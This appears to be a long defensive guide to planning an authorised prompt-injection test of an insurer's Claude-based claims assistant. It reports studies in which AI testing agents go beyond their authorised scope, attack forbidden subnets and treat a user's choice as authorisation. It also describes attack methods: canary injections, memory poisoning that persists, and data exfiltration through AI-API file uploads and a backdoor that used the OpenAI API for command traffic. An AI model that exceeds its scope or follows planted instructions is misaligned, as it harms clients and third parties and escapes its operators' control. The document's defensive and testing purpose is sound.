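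### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Claude's safeguards can block legitimate security work, such as writing an exploit for an authorised test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how security professionals can apply for looser safeguards. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
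|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

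The insurer's testing firm would need Red Team Access. The insurer cannot enrol and lend its access to the firm, because Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply themselves. An established firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a CREST testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs all of the following:

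- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months

Either kind of firm must also attest to controls that include background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

Approval initially covers only the firm's own systems. To work for the insurer, the firm needs separate approval for external use, usually as a "managed service". It can apply for this only after joining the programme, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

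Under a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. A firm that normally hands over all its working notes would have to remove the raw output of its own Claude sessions from them. It could still include the claims assistant's replies, which come from the insurer's account.

An in-house team would not need the external-use approval, but it might have trouble getting access through Bedrock. For now, Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations exempt from its data-retention rules. The team could instead apply with an Enterprise or API account held directly with Anthropic.

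Red Team Access does not give a tester permission to attack the claims assistant. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards for members, and its usage policy "still applies in full", including the ban on bypassing Claude's guardrails. A tester could easily think otherwise, because the tier covers authorised penetration testing and the insurer has authorised a test of its own application.

Red Team Access makes Claude less likely to refuse when a tester asks it for a script that probes the ticket tool. It does not permit the tester to email hidden instructions to the claims assistant. Membership may help the insurer's request, since it shows that Anthropic has already checked the firm.

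The insurer should not enrol the assistant's own account to make the test easier, because that would change the safeguards around the system under test. The results might then not apply to the system that claimants use.

### A permission record for each technique

cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a chapter of a handbook for AI red teams, has a sample statement of work and a long checklist. The checklist asks for technical, legal and executive signatures but has no field for a provider's consent. A client can add a permission record with one line for each technique and company. The insurer's record might look like this two weeks before the test, with invented replies:

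| Technique | Company | Who asks | Reply | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary injection by email | Anthropic | Insurer | Yes, up to 300 attempts | In scope until 12 March |
| Jailbreak wording to reach a canary | Anthropic | Insurer | No | Only in a copy with another model |
| Canary injection through Bedrock | AWS | Insurer | Yes, through the application | In scope until 12 March |
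| Attacks aimed at Bedrock's filters | AWS | Insurer | None | Excluded |
| Injection that changes a ticket | Ticketing company | Insurer | Yes, in a test workspace | In scope until 12 March |
| Use of Claude to prepare attacks | Anthropic | Tester | Red Team Access and managed-service approval | Allowed while both last |

The full record should also give the clause that required permission, the version of the terms, and the place where the insurer keeps the reply.

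### Wording for the contract

The clauses below are a starting point for the parties' lawyers. The first is a carve-out, a written exception that permits something the provider's terms otherwise forbid. It belongs in a letter that the provider signs, because the insurer and tester cannot change those terms on their own.

> **Canary tests.** From [date] to [date], [provider] permits [client] and [tester] to send prompt injections to [model version] through [application and account]. Each injection must be an attempt to trigger an action listed in Annex A. For these tests only, this permission overrides [clause] of [policy and version], and [provider] will not treat the tests as grounds for suspension. The permission does not cover attempts to obtain prohibited content, reach other customers' data or attack [provider]'s servers. Testers [may / may not] use jailbreak wording to trigger a listed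 action.

For the insurer, Annex A could list two actions: writing a code word in a test ticket, and proposing a one-euro payment in a queue that cannot issue payments. Any other action needs a new request, even if the testers consider it harmless.

The remaining clauses belong in the contract between the insurer and the tester. Each party warrants the consents it obtained, meaning it promises that they exist and is liable if they do not.

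> **Consents.** The client warrants that it has obtained every consent marked "client" in the permission record, and the tester warrants the same for every consent marked "tester". Each party will give the other copies of its consents before testing starts. The tester will not use a technique until the line for that technique in the record is complete.

A provider may still suspend an account when the paperwork is in order, so the contract should settle who acts and who pays.

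> **Suspension.** If a provider or host warns the account holder, or restricts or suspends an account, the tester immediately stops sending test traffic to that company. Whoever receives the notice tells the other party within one hour. Testing resumes only after the company agrees in writing. The client bears the cost of the interruption if the tester followed the permission record. Otherwise the tester bears it, up to [amount].

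The insurer also needs a way to handle claims by hand while the assistant is unavailable, because leaving claimants without an answer for a week is a bigger problem than paying for an interruption.

> **Liability.** A party that wrongly warrants that consent was obtained compensates the other for any resulting claims. The tester is liable for actions outside the scope. The client is liable for providers' claims over actions within the scope, unless the tester was negligent. The tester holds professional indemnity insurance that covers tests of AI systems.

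Both parties should compare the caps on their liability. For example, the insurer might owe an uncapped indemnity under OpenAI's terms but recover only a small, capped amount from the tester. The insurer can ask for a higher cap, remove the riskiest technique from the test or accept the difference.

Testers may also find that the flaw is in the provider's own service. If they report it under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, they must not tell any third party about it until Anthropic gives written notice. Read literally, the policy would prevent them from telling the insurer. The insurer should therefore use the permission letter to ask Anthropic for the right to receive such findings.

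> **Flaws in other companies' services.** If the tester suspects a flaw in a provider's, host's or connected service's own system, it stops using the flaw and keeps only the evidence needed to report it. The tester reports the flaw within one business day through the channel named in the permission record, and gives the client the details that the company's rules or permission letter allow. Neither party publishes the flaw before agreeing a date with the company.

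The channel for contacting a provider depends on the type of flaw. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers ordinary security flaws in its websites and systems, and the company promises to acknowledge reports of these within three business days. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, but there is a separate user-safety contact for jailbreaks and similar concerns.

Permissions also go out of date, and providers can withdraw them. Anthropic, for example, can narrow or withdraw a firm's access to the programme if it sees activity that violates its policies.

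> **Expiry.** A permission ends on the date in the record. It ends earlier if the company withdraws it or changes the terms it refers to, or if the client changes the model version, host or tester. The tester then stops using the technique until the client has new written permission.

### Does EU law make model providers take part?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires some of them to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. The tests take place on live systems that support critical or important functions, including functions the firm has outsourced, according to the rule's text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*.

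Only large insurers normally have to do this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) applies the requirement to insurers that have more than €1.5 billion in premiums and more than €10 billion in technical provisions (money set aside for future claims), and that also pass a higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums. Authorities can exempt an insurer whose risks do not justify a test.

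If the test includes a technology supplier, the financial firm must take the measures needed to ensure the supplier's participation, according to the copy of the law in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*. The firm has to pass this duty on to the supplier by contract. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, lists participation in these tests among the obligations for services that support a critical or important function.

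The duty can probably extend to a model provider. The European Commission states that the law's definition of technology services is intentionally broad, in an answer published by the EU's insurance supervisor (EIOPA, *DORA030*). Goodwin treats suppliers of frontier AI as covered by that definition. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (European Supervisory Authorities, 2026), from the EU's three financial supervisors, encourages firms to list their AI components and rehearse AI-assisted attacks, but does not address whether model providers must join a threat-led test.

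Much also depends on whether the claims assistant supports a critical or important function. If claims handlers could easily read the emails themselves for a month, the insurer might decide that it does not. Suppliers' standard contracts may be based on the same assumption. In its *DORA Addendum*, the translation company DeepL generally assumes that its AI services support non-critical functions, and its terms focus on those. DeepL also refuses customers direct audit rights over its subcontractors, because the subcontractors are not parties to the contract. An insurer that uses Claude through Bedrock could meet the same obstacle, because its contract with AWS may not bind Anthropic to take part.

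EU supervisors have direct powers over technology suppliers they designate as critical. The powers set out in the official text on EUR-Lex include inspections and daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. An insurer cannot use those powers to obtain permission for its own testers.

A duty to participate does not authorise every attack either. The European Commission forbids testers to include out-of-scope systems without authorisation. A clause limited to DORA's requirements would not cover a ten-day test of the claims assistant, because that is not a threat-led test. When the insurer next renews its contracts, it should ask for a clause that also covers ordinary injection tests.

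If a supervisor requires a threat-led test, the insurer must submit a plan within three months of the notice and the scope within six. The attack phase then lasts at least twelve weeks. The insurer has to request permission within those first six months without exposing the test, since most staff at the insurer and its suppliers are not supposed to know about it. The European Commission allows suppliers' staff to join the control team, the small group that manages the test. The insurer should make its request through those staff members rather than through the provider's support desk.

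Several financial firms can also run a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include their shared supplier's underlying systems. A model provider might agree more readily to one pooled test than to separate requests from hundreds of banks and insurers.

### What to do after a refusal or no reply

Silence is not permission. The insurer should give each company a deadline and treat a missing reply as a refusal. It can then work through these steps for each technique:

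1. **Find out what the company objects to.** It may dislike the dates, the number of attempts or an unknown testing firm more than the technique itself.
2. **Narrow the technique.** The insurer could offer plain injections without jailbreak wording, fewer attempts or a separate account, and ask again.
3. **Substitute another model.** If the company still refuses, the testers attack a copy of the application that runs on a model the insurer hosts itself.
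4. **Exclude the technique.** If only the real model could answer the question, the final report lists it as untested.

For the third step, the insurer needs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to run. With such a model, no hostile text reaches Anthropic. The insurer must check the model's licence and, if it rents the machines, the host's testing rules.

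A copy of the system that uses another model can still show whether the gateway catches a hostile email, whether the ticket account has too much power, and whether a claims handler would see a false payment. An attack that succeeds on the copy is therefore a reason to fix the application. However, its success rate does not reliably indicate how often Claude would obey the email in the live assistant. The substitute model may be easier or harder to fool and may call tools differently, and the copy lacks Anthropic's safeguards and Bedrock's filters.

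The insurer could also replace the model with a short script that returns the tool requests an attacker would want, such as a change to somebody else's ticket. Testers then see what the rest of the system would allow if an injection worked. This is cheaper than hosting a model and gives the same result each time, but it doesn't test whether an email could make a model produce those requests.

According to the insurer's record, Anthropic refused permission to use jailbreak wording, so the testers use it only on the copy. AWS did not reply to the question about attacks on Bedrock's filters. A substitute would not contain those filters, so the insurer excludes the attacks from the test and tests its own filters instead.

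### A calendar for the claims assistant

The insurer wants a two-week test from 1 March 2027 and starts asking seven weeks earlier.

| Date | Steps |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The insurer saves the current terms and writes to Anthropic, AWS and the ticketing company. The testing firm applies for Red Team Access. |
| 25 January | Anthropic's two-week target for the firm's application passes. If Anthropic has approved it, the firm applies for managed-service approval. |
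| 1 February | The firm may receive its managed-service decision. The insurer reminds companies that have not replied and offers narrower tests. |
| 15 February | The deadline for replies passes. The insurer chooses a fallback for every incomplete line and starts building the copy. |
| 22 February | The insurer and the firm check that the terms have not changed, then sign the contract with the final permission record. |
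| 1 March | Testing starts. Each morning, the insurer's contact checks the model version, the terms and the inbox for abuse notices. |
| 12 March | Testing ends, and the permissions expire. |

If the insurer reached its model through OpenRouter and sent a request on 11 January, it would usually get a reply by 18 January. Anthropic and AWS might take much longer, so the calendar allows five weeks.

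The test can start before the firm has Red Team Access, since the firm's staff can write the emails by hand or with other tools. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it reviews the rest of the application. The insurer should wait for Anthropic's reply to its own request before starting the email injections, even if the firm's approval has arrived.

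## Which rules keep a manipulated agent from doing real harm during the test?

Once the permissions are in place, the testers can send the claims assistant its first hostile email. If the attack works, the assistant may follow the email's instruction to write the code word in the test ticket. It may also save a note to memory, propose a payment, or open a second ticket to explain the first.

The assistant chooses these extra steps itself and takes them with the insurer's credentials, so the tester cannot simply follow Microsoft's rule to stop after the first proof. "An agent under security test is an agent executing exploit attempts", according to AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*. AWS warns that in production, such an agent will really call the tool, send the email and change the memory specified in the attack.

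Anthropic's permission letter in the example covers attempts to trigger two harmless actions. It limits what the testers may try to make the assistant do, but it cannot prevent the assistant from doing something else. The insurer has to prevent that by restricting what the assistant can do.

### Sorting actions by what the client can undo and who is affected

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. In between are actions that the operator can restore exactly, actions that it can make good at a known cost, and actions that take another person or an outside process to repair. Exact restoration has three conditions:

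- somebody saved the earlier state in full
- the operator can put it back without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it

Disclosure therefore counts as irreversible. Deleting a ticket comment does not make a garage forget what it read.

A client cannot just copy these classes from the tools' own labels. MCP servers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but when Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their draft ratings for 481 tools, the two differed for 118. The draft ratings are not reliable either. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, it was usually because he considered the action harder to undo. If the people who invented the scale disagree this often, the insurer and the tester should agree on the class of each action before the test and not leave it to whoever is on duty.

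An action may harm a claimant before anyone reverses it, so reversibility alone is not enough to decide what to allow. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore adds the amount of damage as a second dimension. Testers can more easily ask who would be affected, because each group either can or cannot agree to take part.

The matrix below places each action according to what it would do in the live system, and assigns it one of five treatments:

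- **Free use:** the assistant may do it as often as an attack makes it.
- **Test accounts only:** the action really happens, but in an account, workspace or queue that holds invented data.
- **Simulated response:** a stand-in records the request and returns a plausible reply, and nothing else happens.
- **Human approval:** the application holds the request until a named person releases it.
- **Prohibited:** the application blocks the request and records it.

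| Can the client undo it? | Affects only the assistant's own files | Affects the client's staff or records | Affects claimants, suppliers or other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Free use | Test accounts only | Test accounts only, with the owner's consent |
| Yes, alone and in full | Free use | Test accounts only | Test accounts only, with the owner's consent |
| Only at a cost or with help | Test accounts only | Human approval | Simulated response |
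| No | Simulated response | Simulated response | Prohibited |

One tool may need several entries. The ticket tool, for example, can write a code word or publish a medical report, depending on the text the assistant gives it. If nobody can tell in advance which it will do, the testers treat it as the worse case.

The matrix is stricter than some advice for everyday use. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the operator's control, such as sending email. That makes sense in normal business, where the email has a purpose. In a test, nobody needs the garage to receive a false message, because the blocked request is enough to prove the flaw.

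Human approval also takes more time than clients tend to expect. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack, and their policy would have paused them 1,904 times. At that rate, 300 test emails would produce roughly 470 approval requests, so the insurer should require approval for only a few actions. Testers should record an attack as successful when the assistant requests the action, even if the approver refuses, because the live system may have no approver.

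For the claims assistant, the completed matrix looks like this:

| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Who would be affected | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the policy documents | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Free use, in a copy of the store |
| Save a note to memory | Yes, from a saved copy | Nobody outside the assistant | Free use, in a separate memory store |
| Read or change a ticket | Yes, from a saved copy | Ticketing company | Test accounts only, in the agreed workspace |
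| Propose a payment | Yes, by withdrawing it | Payment department | Test accounts only, in a queue that cannot pay |
| Show a proposal to a claims handler | Only by explaining it afterwards | Claims handler | Human approval by the briefed supervisor |
| Pass a ticket to the customer-service agent | Only with its owner's help | Service department | Human approval, with that agent's messages switched off |
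| Pay out an approved proposal | Only if the recipient returns the money | Recipient | Simulated response: the queue reports "paid" |
| Send an automatic message to a garage | No | Garage | Prohibited |
| Use a tool that is not on the dated list | Unknown, so treated as no | Unknown | Prohibited |

### A copy of the system or the live one?

AWS advises clients to build a separate environment that resembles production, with its own agent, memory, tools and permissions, and to imitate outside services where the test does not need the real ones. It gives similar advice to users of its AI testing product, AWS Security Agent, and adds that the copy should hold no live customer data and no credentials that work in production. A developer can easily copy working production credentials into the test environment by cloning a configuration file, so before the test the insurer should try every credential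 in the copy against the live systems and confirm that each attempt fails.

A copy makes the results less realistic, and some of the differences matter a great deal for prompt injection. A planted document that turns up in almost every search of a 20-document store may never appear in searches of a store with 40,000. The copy may also lack the months of notes in the live assistant's memory. A claimant named "Test Person" may lead the model to treat the exchange as an exercise. Scarfone and colleagues also warn that administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings and loosen them again afterwards.

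The insurer can reduce these differences by copying the full set of policy documents, which contain no personal data, and by filling the copy's memory with several months of invented claims. Its staff can then compare the system prompt, model version, filters, tools and account rights in the copy with those in the live system. If an attack succeeds in the copy and every part it used matches the live system, the insurer has good reason to treat the live system as vulnerable. A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety, because the live assistant may have a document, a note or a permission that the copy lacks.

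For most injection tests, the copy seems clearly the better choice. It is less realistic, but the insurer can partly make up for that by comparing its settings with the live system's. If a live test sent a claimant's medical report to a garage, the insurer could not take it back. Testers need the live system for some questions, such as whether the email company's filter catches the message or whether the night shift notices the attack. EU rules can also require certain financial firms to test live systems. In those cases, the testers should use an invented claimant, attempt only actions that the insurer can fully undo, and work while somebody who can stop the test is watching. For the claims assistant, a live test would also need new consent from the ticketing company, which has agreed only to tests in a separate workspace.

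### Data, recipients, limits and labels

An agent may use any contact detail it reads, so invented data must not lead to a real person. Every email address, telephone number and bank account in the false claims should belong to the insurer or the tester. A made-up address at a real email provider could belong to a real person.

Restricting the agent to **controlled recipients** takes a technical limit as well as a written rule. *What is AI red teaming?*, a page by the testing firm SecureLayer7, gives "do not actually email customers, do not actually move money" as examples of damage limits. The mail server in the test copy should deliver only to a short list of addresses and hold everything else for inspection.

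**Limits on spending and requests** guard against loops. An agent may retry for hours after an error, and two agents can answer each other's tickets all night. The insurer might allow 40 test emails a day and 300 in total, with at most 15 tool requests per email and a daily spending limit on the tester's gateway login. The application and the gateway enforce these limits. If a limit ends a run early, the testers record it as cut short, not as a failed attack.

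**Labels** let staff distinguish the test from a real attack. Scarfone and colleagues recommended listing the IP addresses of the testers' machines for this purpose. Those addresses still identify the first email, but every later request comes from the insurer's own servers. The insurer therefore gives each test email a unique reference, and the application attaches it to the resulting model calls, tool requests and memory entries. The reference belongs in metadata that the model does not see, because the word "test" in an email might change how the model responds. The planted text also needs its own code word, because metadata is lost when a person or another agent copies the text elsewhere.

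At least one of the **monitoring staff** needs to know about the test, even if the insurer wants to find out whether the others notice it. For unannounced tests, Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state how staff should handle and escalate what they detect, mainly so that nobody reports a breach to outsiders by mistake. The insurer could brief the head of security monitoring and the claims supervisor, and give both the list of references. Staff would then escalate alerts inside the company as usual until they reach one of these two, who would treat an alert as a real attack if its reference is not on the list.

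The testers' log supports that decision. Scarfone and colleagues ask that it record the time, the tester's name, the source and target systems, the tool and the command. For an injection test, the "command" is the exact text of the email.

### When to stop, and how

Anyone working on the claims assistant's test should be able to call a stop, and must do so if:

- a real person's data appears in a reply, ticket or log
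- a message reaches an address that is not on the list
- the assistant carries out an action that the matrix prohibits
- a test code word appears in a live system or in a place missing from the inventory
- the logs stop recording, or nobody can reach the insurer's contact
- there are signs of a real intruder

If the assistant does something unexpected, the insurer should halt everything the assistant can reach and then reopen one part at a time, because nobody yet knows where the injected text has spread. Scarfone and colleagues observe that organisations often suspend only the work on the systems involved in an incident, which is reasonable when the tester knows what each command touched. The insurer's named contact decides in writing when to resume, after the team has found the cause.

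The way to stop the assistant must not depend on its cooperation. The model may not follow an instruction to stop, and the instruction would do nothing about tasks that other software has already queued. The stop procedure should work like this:

1. The application refuses all further tool requests. Cutting off the model alone is not enough, because a reply that has already arrived may contain a request.
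2. The insurer and the ticketing company revoke the assistant's credentials for the tickets, the payment queue and the document store.
3. The insurer pauses the test mailbox, scheduled jobs and automatic rules.
4. The service department suspends its own agent if that agent may have read a test ticket.
5. The testers save the logs, tickets and memory before anyone cleans up.

Some services keep accepting a login token until it expires, even after its owner has revoked it, so the test credentials should last only minutes or hours. They should also be separate from the live assistant's credentials, so that stopping the test doesn't stop real claims. The team should rehearse before 1 March by giving the assistant a long harmless task, triggering the stop and measuring how long requests keep getting through. If only the ticketing company can revoke a token and its support desk closes at five,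 the testers should finish before then.

### Planted text that outlives the test

A hostile email can leave copies of its text in the mailbox, the assistant's memory, the retrieval store, a ticket and the notes of any other agent that reads the ticket. According to AWS, a common mistake is letting test attacks pollute a live agent's memory and later affect how it treats real users.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such text survives, using 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent encountered malicious content during an ordinary task and later received a harmless task to which that content might be relevant. The content remained in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% of all cases the agent later recalled it, followed it and caused the harm the researchers had defined.

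In one illustration, which could come from an insurer, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to the wrong account. An agent could lose a canary's expiry date in the same way, so testers cannot make a canary safe by adding "ignore this after 12 March".

*Bad Memory* (2026) found that models that refused to carry out a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could still act on it. Some agents also moved risky instructions into files that they trusted more. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that a planted rule could still work after many harmless interactions.

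Deleting the email is also not enough. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent can turn an instruction into a rule and apply it after the original content is gone. *MemoryDojo* (2026) counts the original entry separately from other memory entries that have picked up its harmful content, because a later session may retrieve only one of them. A search for the exact wording would miss a copy that the agent had paraphrased.

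Starting with the first email, the testers should therefore keep an **inventory of planted text**. Each entry gives the reference, the exact text, the code word, the time, every place the text could reach and the person who will remove it. After each run, the testers search for the code word and add any new places they find.

Asking the assistant to forget what it learned does not always remove the malicious content, and the assistant can lose legitimate memories in the process. When Chen and colleagues tested a neutral request to repair the memory, the malicious content disappeared or became harmless in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. The agent also kept all the legitimate memories it needed in only 56.1% of the cases, with a range of 21% to 93% across individual combinations.

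Because the test assistant has its own memory store, the insurer has the easier option of deleting the whole store and restoring the copy it saved before the test. On a live system, this could destroy other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a complete file after somebody else had edited it, they erased the later edit in all eight trials. A live system has to be cleaned up entry by entry, which is another reason to test on a copy.

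Someone then has to check the removal. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the memory for the instruction or a paraphrase of it, then asking a related question in a new session to see whether the answer reflects it. The same two steps can also be used to check a clean-up. Chen and colleagues judged a repair by comparing the stored data before and after, and did not accept the agent's statement that it had deleted something as evidence.

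| Place | Removal | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test mailbox | The insurer deletes the emails, including archived copies. | Search for every reference and code word. |
| Retrieval store | The insurer deletes the copy and its index. | Confirm that no planted document reached the live store. |
| Memory | The insurer restores the copy saved before the test. | Read the entries, then submit a similar claim in a new session. |
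| Test tickets | The ticketing company deletes the workspace with its history and attachments. | Try to open the tickets with the assistant's old account. |
| Customer-service agent | The service department removes the planted entries. | Read its notes, then ask it about a similar ticket. |
| Logs | The insurer keeps them as evidence and bars AI tools from reading them. | Confirm who and what still has access. |

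The inventory should also list backups, because restoring one in May could bring back a document planted in March. The testers should reserve the last day, 12 March, for the clean-up. The new session needs to run before Anthropic's permission ends that day, because it will show Claude any planted text that has survived.

### Testers who use AI agents themselves

Many testers now give part of the work to their own agent, which creates a second source of unplanned actions. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in a controlled experiment with 40 people, matched in 20 pairs mainly by their experience of penetration testing. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours, an identical copy of the network and the same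 written scope.

Participants who used the model averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those who worked without one. Fifteen of the 20 with the model also went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without. The first group made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the second made eight, with a scan of a whole forbidden subnet counted as one attempt. An agent that worked alone with the same model made 73.

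Four participants made 87% of the 505 out-of-scope attempts, so the total exaggerates what a typical tester did. But after the researchers removed those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 testers with the model had still gone out of scope, compared with two of the 16 without it. Greater productivity doesn't explain the gap either, since the group with the model had less than three times as many findings but over 60 times as many out-of-scope attempts.

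In one logged case, a participant asked the model to check the connection to two permitted subnets, and the model also found and tested a third subnet. Another model refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. In a third case, the model listed a forbidden network among several options, and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

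The study covers one network and one model. Yu and colleagues chose that model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised tests by refusing on safety grounds, so a more cautious one might have produced fewer violations. The figures are a poor forecast for any particular testing firm, but much better evidence that having a person in charge does not keep an agent within the scope.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with no person involved. To make the temptation as strong as possible, it used 30 security tasks whose goal lay outside the stated scope. In one, the agent had to find out whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted ticket, without changing who owned any ticket, but an internal function let the agent assign the ticket to itself. Across all the tasks, the models went outside the scope in 13% to 66% of runs, or about 4% to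 62% after a correction for false alarms by the AI judge. Caldwell and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound because real tests usually offer a permitted route to the goal.

In more than half of the runs that broke the rules, the agent did not submit the secret it had been sent to find. A client who read only the final results would have mistaken those runs for harmless failures.

Formal wording made no consistent difference, and the models broke a full set of rules of engagement about as often as a casual sentence with the same content. Clear instructions can still help when the problem is a misunderstanding. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), no agent proposed an out-of-scope command once the researchers had added explicit scope statements. But those statements were complete by design, and the experiment included no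 injected text. A testing firm will rarely have a complete scope statement, and its agent will read hostile text throughout the test, including text the firm's own staff planted.

Written instructions for a testing agent should cover how it treats what it reads. Under the sample rules in *ATOBench* (2026), the agent must treat everything that comes from the target as evidence, never as instructions, and must not stop just because the target's content describes the system as secure.

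The scope also needs to be enforced outside the model. Yu and colleagues suggest checking each tool call against the list of permitted targets and sending all traffic through a proxy that blocks any other target. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a testing program that carries the scope in a signed digital token. The token lists the permitted hosts, the most intrusive action allowed, the time window and the operator. The program checks every action against the token, and the scope can be narrowed during a run but never widened.

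AWS Security Agent runs in a network that blocks every address the customer has not listed. Customers can also list addresses that the application needs but the agent should not attack, such as a login service. AWS warns that test data, including credentials, may be sent to those addresses, so the list should be short.

Network limits would not be enough for the insurer. The test workspace and the live tickets are on the same ticketing server, so a network rule that lets the agent reach one also lets it reach the other. Only the credentials can separate them, so the testing agent's login must give access only to the test workspace.

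Some violations would pass both controls. Suppose the testing agent sees that a plain injection has failed and rewrites it as a jailbreak, which Anthropic refused to allow in this test. The new email goes to a permitted address from a permitted account. A second model could check the agent's actions before they run, an approach that *ScopeJudge* (2026) examines, but with at most 40 emails a day a person can read each new text. The contract could include this clause:

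> **AI agents used by the tester.** The tester names every AI agent it will use. Each agent runs on a machine that can reach only in-scope addresses. Its credentials open only the test accounts and expire at the end of each day. A member of the tester's staff approves every new attack text before an agent sends it. Selecting an option that an agent proposes does not extend the scope. The tester gives the client a complete log of each agent's actions, including failed and blocked ones.

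## How can data leave through AI-API traffic, and how is that tested?

The claims assistant cannot work without the AI service, so the insurer's firewall has to include Amazon Bedrock in the gateway's list of permitted addresses. If some employees use Claude or ChatGPT at their desks, the firewall also lets their computers connect to Anthropic and OpenAI. Data can leave through any of these connections without breaking a firewall rule.

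Everyone who uses Anthropic's API sends requests to the same host name, and the key in each request determines which account it belongs to. A rule that permits this domain therefore permits requests for any customer's account. Malware on the insurer's server could use an attacker's key to send data to the attacker's account.

Encryption prevents the firewall from seeing the key, the text of the request or the function it calls. Unless the insurer decrypts the traffic, it can see only the host name, the time and the approximate size. Size is a poor sign of theft because AI requests are normally long. One claim with its correspondence and policy wording can be larger than a stolen list of a hundred claimants.

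*How we contain Claude across products* describes how Anthropic came to see this problem in its own software. The company had thought of its list of permitted domains as a filter on destinations, but it now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker can use every function the domain offers.

The data can end up in the client's own account with the AI service, in another customer's account there, on a server that the provider's machines contact, or on a server that a user's browser contacts. A control that works for one of these paths often doesn't work for the others.

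### Data placed in prompts

Even without an attacker, an application can send the model more data than the client intended. If the claims assistant's search matches too broadly, the assistant may add another claimant's medical report to the prompt. The report then goes to the insurer's own account at a host the insurer has a contract with.

Whether that is exfiltration depends on what the insurer has permitted. If the insurer has prohibited sending medical data to Bedrock, the report has left without permission even if nobody reads it. How long the host or provider keeps the text is a separate question for the contract.

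Security researchers have less to publish about this path than about the others, because the traffic goes where the client intended and no vendor has a flaw to fix. Clients can test it more easily than the others because their own gateway handles every prompt. The testers plant a fake record that the assistant should not need for a particular claim, submit the claim, and search the gateway's copy of the prompt for the record.

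### Data sent to another customer's account

In 2025, Anthropic gave network access to Claude's code sandbox, a closed-off environment where Claude runs programs. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of sites, which were mostly for installing software but also included Anthropic's own API.

*Claude Pirate*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes an attack through that entry. When a user asked Claude to summarise a document, hidden instructions in it made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file. Claude then uploaded the file to Anthropic's file storage with a key that Rehberger had supplied, so it appeared in his account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, and the attack could make several uploads.

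Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. An hour later, he received a reply that it was a model-safety issue and out of scope. Anthropic corrected this on 30 October, confirmed that it accepts reports of such flaws, and blamed a mistake in its process. A client should expect similar confusion when its testers report that a prompt can make a system send data out over the network.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the same upload from Cowork. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token that the machine received, so an attacker's key no longer works. Rehberger had suggested in October that the sandbox be tied to the user's account.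 Anthropic put the proxy on the user's side because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

Intruders can use this path without involving a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that the company's incident responders discovered in July 2025, in a network where the intruders had been present for several months. The intruders left encrypted commands in OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants. The backdoor fetched the commands, ran them, and posted the results back to the API as compressed and encrypted messages. Both the commands and the results crossed the victim's network as traffic to and from OpenAI.

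OpenAI disabled the key and account it believed the intruders had used, and found that the account had not called any of its models. Microsoft says the intruders misused a normal function and did not exploit a flaw. OpenAI had scheduled the Assistants API for retirement in August 2026, which closes that channel, but any AI service that stores files or messages for its customers could be used the same way.

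### Data sent out by the provider's own servers

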